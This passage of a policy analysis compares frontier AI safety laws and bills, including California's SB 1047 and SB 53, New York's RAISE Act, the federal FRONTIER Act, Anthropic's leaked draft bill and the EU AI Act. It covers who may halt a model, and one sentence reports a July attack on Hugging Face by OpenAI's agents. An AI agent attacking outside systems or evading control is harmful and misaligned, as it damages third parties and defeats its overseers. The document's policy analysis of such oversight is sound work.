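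None of those three provisions reached the final law. In an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but does not say which opponent asked for which change. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

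The last column compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he signed, to show how much of the vetoed bill survived.

| Clause | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Lost, kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Partly lost: low-revenue developers. Gained: cheaper models |
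| Before training | Certify that the model is safe, or add safeguards | Secure the model, write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down | No separate duty | Lost |
| Before release | Test, add safeguards, don't release at unreasonable risk | Test, add safeguards, don't release at unreasonable risk | Publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments | Lost: the release ban. Gained: the public report |
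| Safety plan | Send it to the state | Publish it, with redactions | Publish it, with redactions | Kept |
| Outside audits | Not compulsory | Every year from 2026 | None | Lost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Partly lost: speed. Gained: the 24-hour rule |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
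| Enforcement | Attorney general, advised by a new agency | Attorney general, with audit rules from an existing agency | Attorney general | Kept, without the audit rules |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of development costs excluding labor, then 30 percent | 10 percent of the model's computing costs, then 30 percent, only after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Lost: most of the amount. Gained: fines without harm |

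Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model, and a thief copies the model's weights because the company's security was poor, but nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to report the theft within 72 hours and could have been fined up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation. Under SB 53, it doesn't have to report the theft, because unauthorized access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company could still be fined up to $1 million if its poor security violated its own safety framework.

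If the company skips a test that its safety plan requires and nothing bad happens, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the test but couldn't have collected a fine unless skipping it put the public in imminent danger. SB 53 is therefore stricter about harmless lapses but far milder about disasters. The second change matters more to a company deciding whether to keep an expensive safeguard.

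The revenue threshold creates another gap. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on a startup that had raised $2 billion and spent $150 million training a model. If the startup earned less than $500 million a year, SB 53 would require it only to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general couldn't fine the startup for ignoring even these duties.

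SB 53 covers some models that SB 1047 would have missed, because it has no minimum training cost. If the cost of 10^26 operations falls to $50 million, a large developer will still have to assess and report on a model trained with that many operations.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and ignored how people use them. SB 53, which he signed, does the same. The objection is weaker against SB 53, since a report about a harmless model costs much less than a yearly audit of one. Still, if SB 1047's main defect was how it selected models, legislators kept that defect and instead removed the audits and most of the fines.

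### Which changes Anthropic had asked for

Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 is the best public record of what a developer wanted. In a letter to Newsom the next month, Anthropic (2024) judged that the August amendments had left the bill "halfway between" the company's suggestions and the original version. SB 53 was much closer to what Anthropic had suggested.

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
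|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | Yes |
| No references to perjury | Yes | Yes |
| No uniform price rules for AI and computing | Yes | Yes |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | Yes |
| No catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No | Yes |
| No contractors in the whistleblower rules | Partly | Yes |
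| No state enforcement of what a safety plan must contain | Partly | Yes |
| After a catastrophe, courts consider the quality of the developer's safety plan | Yes | No |

SB 53 fulfills every request in the table except the one that would have exposed developers to more legal risk. Anthropic had called that request the core of its proposal. It wanted companies to be free to design their own safety plans but to share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. An injured person can still sue under California's ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 doesn't require courts to consider the company's safety plan.

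In August 2024 Anthropic had also said that disclosure wasn't enough, because companies might announce very weak safety practices "while facing only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". This describes the biggest weakness in SB 53, which Anthropic nevertheless endorsed a year later. It may have preferred a weak law to another veto, so the endorsement doesn't show that it had stopped wanting liability.

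The close match doesn't prove that legislators were following Anthropic's instructions. Other companies had made some of the same requests. Calvin says the price rules were dropped because startups and larger companies feared side effects, and the Frontier Model Division because people worried about overhead. Wiener also had a good reason to reuse a list of objections he already knew. But the match is evidence that SB 53 didn't simply put the advice of Newsom's expert group into law.

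### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, near the end of the time she had to consider it, and only after legislators had agreed to change it. According to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the text she signed still defined covered developers by their computing costs, and legislators had promised to replace that definition in the new year. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

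| Clause | As the legislature passed it | As amended | Lost, kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above a level of computing costs | Developers of frontier models with revenue over $500 million | Changed to match California |
| Before release | Publish a safety plan | No duty to publish the plan before release | Partly lost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Kept |
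| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office that can write rules | Gained |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Lost: nine-tenths |

The change to the timing of safety plans, which IAPP reports, could matter more than it appears to. If a company has to publish its plan before it releases a model, outsiders can object while the company can still delay the release.

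Hochul's influence on the fines is fairly clear. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty. She got that figure for a first violation, and the legislature kept a higher one for repeat violations. This looks like an ordinary compromise, though it's unclear who persuaded Hochul that $1 million was enough.

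The legislature had already limited the fine for the biggest developers before Hochul was involved. It replaced the original bill's fines of 5 and 15 percent of a company's computing spending with flat amounts of $10 million and $30 million, the same fines a company that spent $200 million would have faced under the original bill. A company that spent $1 billion would have faced a first fine of $50 million under the original bill, $10 million under the version that passed, and $1 million under the final law.

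New York also added a defense that California doesn't have. A large developer may argue that another person or factor caused the alleged harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. This is reasonable when a criminal has gone to great lengths to defeat a model's safeguards, but less reasonable when the safeguards were supposed to stop that kind of criminal. Courts may find the two cases hard to separate.

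In return, the final law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication duties. California had removed the closest equivalent from SB 53, replacing the attorney general's power to update definitions with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature.

### Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 was already close to SB 53, which California had enacted. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Unlike SB 53, it also required developers of large chatbots that children might use to publish a child protection plan, as Broadband Breakfast describes.

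The White House called the Utah bill "unfixable" in its letter, which left Doug Fiefia, the bill's author, with no obvious concession to make. The bill didn't require audits or ban risky releases, but it still died in the state Senate, which suggests that sponsors can't always get a bill through by making it milder. The administration also objects to state AI laws in general, so it might have opposed an even milder Utah bill. Fiefia won a state Senate seat in November and will be able to vote on bills there.

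Colorado's 2024 AI Act targeted discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it shows that a law can be weakened after a governor signs it. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the act in court, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have pushed legislators to replace the act, but legislators may also have decided that it was unworkable.

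### Bills that added outside checks

Some state bills have also become stronger. Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, added annual independent audits, the requirement that California had cut from SB 53 ten months earlier. California itself returned to outside checks in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

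These measures give some support to the strategy of starting with disclosure and adding powers later. They also suggest that requiring audits was politically possible in at least one state. But Illinois acted in a different year and under a different governor, so its decision doesn't show that Newsom would have signed a bill with audits in 2025.

### Did the amendments weaken the bills or save them?

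Critics of SB 53 think industry damaged it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, writes that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying" and lost provisions on safety and liability. Defenders can reply that the alternative was no law, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, or that many of the lost clauses deserved to be cut. Each explanation fits some of the changes, so it makes sense to judge the changes clause by clause.

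Several of the 2024 amendments to SB 1047 look like corrections. Critics pointed to a specific flaw, and legislators often replaced the clause with one that worked better. No one can honestly swear to how strangers will use a model that doesn't exist yet, and moving the tests from before training to before release fixed much of that problem. Removing the rule on uniform prices did not reduce safety, because the rule had little to do with catastrophes.

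Lower fines were almost certainly one of the concessions New York legislators made to get their bill signed. Hochul could have vetoed it, and she signed it after they promised to change it. She might have accepted larger fines if they had refused to lower them, but they had little reason to risk a veto after seeing Newsom veto SB 1047 in California.

Removing audits from SB 53 is harder to defend. They would have started in 2030, so companies had more than four years to prepare and the state had time to work out what an audit should measure. The closest thing to a specific objection is Anthropic's earlier concern about SB 1047, which would have required auditors to decide whether a company had taken "reasonable care". SB 53 doesn't impose that duty, so an auditor could have checked whether a company was following its own framework, which is much simpler.

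It's also unclear what California got in return for dropping the audits. The September analysis still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and three other business groups as opposed unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom's approval mattered more than theirs, but his veto message hadn't mentioned audits, though he may have objected to them privately.

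Some opponents can't be won over with amendments. After the August 2024 changes to SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked California's legislators for improving the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Anthropic was more open to persuasion. It refused to support the bill in July, but in August it thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A concession is worth making only if it changes the mind of someone whose support matters, and even Anthropic's change of mind didn't prevent the veto.

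The 2024 amendments to SB 1047 seem to have been partly fixes to the bill and partly concessions to win support. The late cuts to SB 53 were more clearly a loss for safety, although Newsom might not have signed the bill without them. Wiener's caution was reasonable either way, because SB 1047, the stronger bill, had not become law.

Dated drafts showing who asked for each change would help settle the question, especially alongside messages between Wiener and the governor's office. If Newsom's staff warned in August 2025 that he wouldn't sign a bill with audits or a $10 million fine, then those cuts were necessary to get the bill signed. If trade groups asked for the cuts and kept opposing the bill afterward, and the governor's office never asked for them, Winshell's interpretation would be much stronger.

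Legislators could also run a partial test by reintroducing one clause at a time. A one-page bill that required companies to report stolen model weights, even when nobody had been hurt, would cost little to comply with and be hard to call badly drafted. If the companies that said they wanted a clearer law supported it, that would be evidence that they had been objecting to real defects. If they fought it as hard as they fought SB 1047, the drafting was probably never their main concern.

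## Federal rules: would one national standard tighten or loosen the limits?

One clause in a federal law could override the limits that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Federal law outranks state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, which is called preemption. Congress could then replace the state rules with a stricter rule, a weaker one or none, and it has considered bills of each kind since 2025.

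### One state audit law under two kinds of preemption

Suppose Illinois requires developers to have an outside audit every year, and Congress then passes a law that requires one every two years.

Under ordinary preemption, the federal rule becomes the only rule. Developers are audited every two years, and Illinois can't require audits more often. Under floor preemption, the federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Illinois keeps its yearly audit, but a state law requiring one every five years would be overridden.

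Real laws are harder to rank. If Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan, and the federal audit also judges whether the plan is adequate, it isn't obvious which law protects people more. Judges would probably have to decide, unless Congress gave the job to someone else. Comparing the laws clause by clause would help, because a company could then be required to undergo both the yearly Illinois audit and the deeper federal one.

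Supporters of ordinary preemption want to spare companies from having to follow different laws in different states. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety, where only a few states have acted and New York changed its definitions to match California's.

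### How easily executive rules end

Presidents can also set federal rules without Congress, but such rules are easy to remove. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. Under it, companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in red-team tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly.

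Commerce hadn't finished the rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. He needed only a signature to revoke the order, whereas repealing a finished rule would normally have taken months because an agency has to propose the repeal and consider public comments. The order's most lasting effect may be its threshold of 10^26 operations, which California later used in SB 53.

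A president can impose a limit just as quickly. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic cut off access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. This is about as clear a constraint as the US government has placed on a frontier developer, though it lasted less than three weeks. It probably explains much of what Anthropic asked Congress for later that year.

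### Attempts to override state law

The broadest attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have removed limits without setting a federal safety standard. The Senate struck it from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

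Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. The order can't cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out at the time. But if a state drops a bill to protect its broadband money, the effect is the same as if Congress had overruled it.

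In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. Unlike the moratorium, it would also have required developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

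Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft takes the current floor on state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

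On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the vote. Under the doctrine of implied preemption, courts can set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law even if Congress never wrote a preemption clause. But a policy statement gives only the agency's view, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law that state laws could conflict with.

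### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into smaller bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte's own announcement and the legislative history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both date its introduction to 23 July. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Carson's group ARI, gives a Tuesday, which would be 21 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, when the earlier draft came out.

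The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October.

| | FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make rules | A new under secretary at Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them every year | Almost none |
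| Who can halt a model | The secretary of commerce, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if Commerce asks |
| Harm that must be imminent | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Where the harm must come from | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; a model that evades control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades control |
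| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the license | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws overridden | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

The left column follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The right column relies on Hashim and on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

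On paper, the FRONTIER Act is much stricter than California's SB 53. It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. Developers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, while SB 53 doesn't cover thefts that cause no harm. The Act would also apply to some low-revenue startups that SB 53 doesn't cover. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once they had spent $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years.

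But the Act may remove the state rules before its own take effect. Suppose it became law on 1 March 2027. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so from that day California would apparently have to stop enforcing its requirement that developers publish a framework. The federal requirement wouldn't begin until 1 March 2028. The clause bars only "new" obligations, so California could argue that its existing law survives. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause.

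The gap could last longer for the Act's most demanding duty. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. That duty would start a year after Commerce licenses the first evaluator able to take on a client. The Act sets Commerce a deadline for writing the licensing rules, but not for granting a license. If Commerce never licensed an evaluator, the duty would never start, and states couldn't fill the gap.

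Commerce could also raise the thresholds that decide which companies the Act covers, but not lower them. If a better training method produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

The evaluators' standard is also looser than it sounds, because the Act treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits but carried a 1-in-20 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would seem to pass, since the expected damage is $50 billion. An evaluator might reject this reasoning, but a company's lawyers could cite the Act's definition to defend it.

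### Who should be able to switch off a model

The sharpest difference between the two texts concerns emergencies. Both require an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could then suspend the model immediately, without warning the company if there was no time. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The first order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which the company could challenge in court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could get up to ten years in prison.

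Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a judge, who would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. He also says Commerce would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

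Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model, since it would also take that power from state courts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, found the draft unacceptable. He thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

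Anthropic had some reason to be afraid, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend two models in June. Bullock suggests that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power if they didn't trust the people who would hold it. This seems a fair argument for checks on the secretary of commerce. But it isn't a very good one for making the public wait while lawyers prepare a case, because a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, unlike the release of a biological weapon.

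The FRONTIER Act already includes several such checks. The secretary has to give reasons, can't repeat the initial 45-day order on the same facts, and must make a new finding every 90 days to keep a final order in force. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still limit one for other reasons, such as export controls. Shortening the wait for a judge from several weeks to perhaps one would protect companies better than Anthropic's approach does, and at less risk to everyone else.

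The threshold for action drew complaints too. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is a weakness, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Both take their figures from California, which uses them mainly to decide which risks a company must assess and report. A threshold that works for reporting may be far too high for deciding when the government can step in to prevent a disaster.

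Mowshowitz argues that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents wouldn't have triggered any requirements under such thresholds. He is probably right about halting the model but seems wrong about reporting the attack, because the FRONTIER Act covers a loss of control regardless of the damage, and Anthropic says its draft covers models that break containment and reach outside systems.

### Anthropic's reply, and the complaint from the other side

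Anthropic based the draft on its June policy framework, where it argued that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, replied that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement at length. Cimino said that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety law that didn't also constrain regulation. He promised these changes or further work:

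- Anthropic will rewrite the preemption clause, so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.
- It will reconsider the risk thresholds and look at stricter incident reporting.
- It will propose requirements for evaluators and ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.
- It will explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

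Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called the bill's preemption wording "not precise enough", and this is the only part it firmly promised to change. Cimino defended requiring a meaningful standard of proof before the government can halt a model, but said the standard couldn't be so high that the government never used the power. He added that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. If the wording makes that clear, Calvin's objection is somewhat weaker at the federal level but just as strong for state courts.

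Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Adding that power would be a simple way for Anthropic to show that it wants the procedure to work in an emergency.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, thinks Anthropic's ideas go too far. In August, two months before the draft leaked, he attacked Amodei's plans for federal oversight, saying models would wait in line for tests at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory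 capture"* describes how he had already accused the company of seeking capture in October 2025, over its support for state laws.

A queue would be a serious drawback, especially if a slow agency held up harmless models. But the complaint hardly applies to the leaked draft, under which evaluators would visit periodically and Commerce would have to go to court to stop a release. It applies better to the agency that Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator-elect, campaigned for, which could block releases and order a pause.

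According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks defended the administration in June when Commerce's directive took Anthropic's models offline with what the company says was 90 minutes' warning. After the November elections, he warned that if the government had the power to approve models, Democrats would use it for censorship. His worry about federal power, like Anthropic's, seems to depend partly on who holds it.

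### Congress after the November elections

The elections on 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They take control in January, which makes ordinary preemption of state laws less likely but doesn't give them the votes to pass a strong law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump, whose administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

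Voters seemed to care about AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined the two, and many people who dislike a nearby data center may have no opinion on frontier safety.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill formally before Congress was still the July version. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first, so the new version will probably need a new bill number.

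Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The committee system had already slowed him down. The original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September nothing had reached the floor.

A single committee for AI might avoid this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't taken a position. The dispute could affect what the law says as well as how quickly it passes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce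 Department halt models, while a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give that power to Homeland Security.

Other proposals would also take up Congress's time. Before the election, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat, wants independently verified safety standards backed by fines. If these groups can't agree, the state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

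### What would make a federal law stronger than the laws it displaces

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Floor preemption comes close to guaranteeing this, because even a weak federal law would leave stronger state laws in force. Under ordinary preemption, the public could lose protection if the federal duties were weak or officials didn't enforce them.

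If Congress insists on ordinary preemption, the easiest problem to fix is timing, by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty is in force. If Commerce hasn't licensed any evaluators, Illinois should be able to keep requiring its own audits. This would add no burden for companies if Commerce licensed evaluators on time.

The agency also needs power to tighten the rules without returning to Congress. The FRONTIER Act largely provides that power over the content of safety frameworks but not over coverage, since the thresholds can only go up. Anthropic's draft provides little power over either. New York's new office can consider further reporting and publication duties, so replacing it with a federal law that no agency could update would probably loosen the limits within a few years, even if the law looked stricter at first.

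Finally, someone outside the administration has to be able to enforce the law, because a president can neglect a statute even without the power to repeal it. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue developers, which is its best protection against the fate of Biden's order. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations puts the state's case on hold, and a small federal penalty might end it. The protection would be much more reliable if states could continue whenever the federal case stalled or settled for a small sum.

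## How the European Union's rules changed under pressure

The European Union's AI Act, the kind of law that Congress is still debating, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds anyone who offers a highly capable model in any member state. Companies and governments tried to weaken the rules for these models before the Act passed, and again while experts worked out the details. They won substantial concessions, especially on discrimination and copyright. But the duties meant to prevent catastrophes remained largely intact, and a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act did not change them.

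The Act has separate rules for models and products. One set applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, which people can use for many different tasks. Another applies to high-risk AI systems, whatever model they run on. These are products for sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. In 2023 most negotiators called general-purpose models "foundation models".

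### The negotiations of late 2023

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have to agree on a text. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models. By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted a stricter regime for "high-impact" models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it would include red-teaming before release and outside audits afterward.

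At a meeting on 9 November, several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Companies could choose whether to join a code of conduct, and those that joined would be bound by it, but there would be no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

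The Commission offered a compromise that kept the stricter tier but weakened the rules overall. The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models trained with computing power above a set threshold must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

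The three governments lost on their main point, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But Parliament didn't get most of the other duties it had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and outside audits didn't become compulsory.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) credits two start-ups with changing the governments' minds. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover only the uses of AI and not the models, and the German government took up the same argument. The main lobbyist for Mistral AI, a French developer, was Cédric O, who had said as France's digital minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

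Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) that industry accounted for 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year, but later lowered the figure to 78 percent. Taylor Wessing, which wasn't campaigning, also attributed the three governments' reversal to pressure from their national AI companies. The evidence that lobbying changed a position is stronger here than for most of the American bills, but lobbying may not have been the only cause, since France and Germany had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry.

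It's harder to say how much this weakened the final Act. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result a major victory for the big technology companies and quotes Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch, who found the Act "perfectly manageable for us". But the group also notes that GPT-4 was then the only system above the computing threshold for the Act's heaviest duties. Those duties didn't yet apply to Mistral, so Mensch's comment is little evidence of how hard they would be for OpenAI to meet.

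### How the Code of Practice got weaker

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the details of how to do so to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part.

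Model developers were outnumbered, and Google complained to the Commission that the other participants "heavily outweighed" them. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had much better access. The experts who chaired the working groups held special workshops for developers, and nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, officials normally considered only the top ten, and participants couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

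That draft came out in March 2025 and was weaker than the second, from the previous December, in several places. Corporate Europe Observatory compares these clauses:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Optional, unless the risk is foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
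| Datasets from other companies | Carry out copyright "due diligence" | Make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" |

Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make the provisions on discrimination optional. Both also objected to the copyright clauses. The drafters then did roughly what the companies wanted, which is fairly strong evidence that the companies influenced them.

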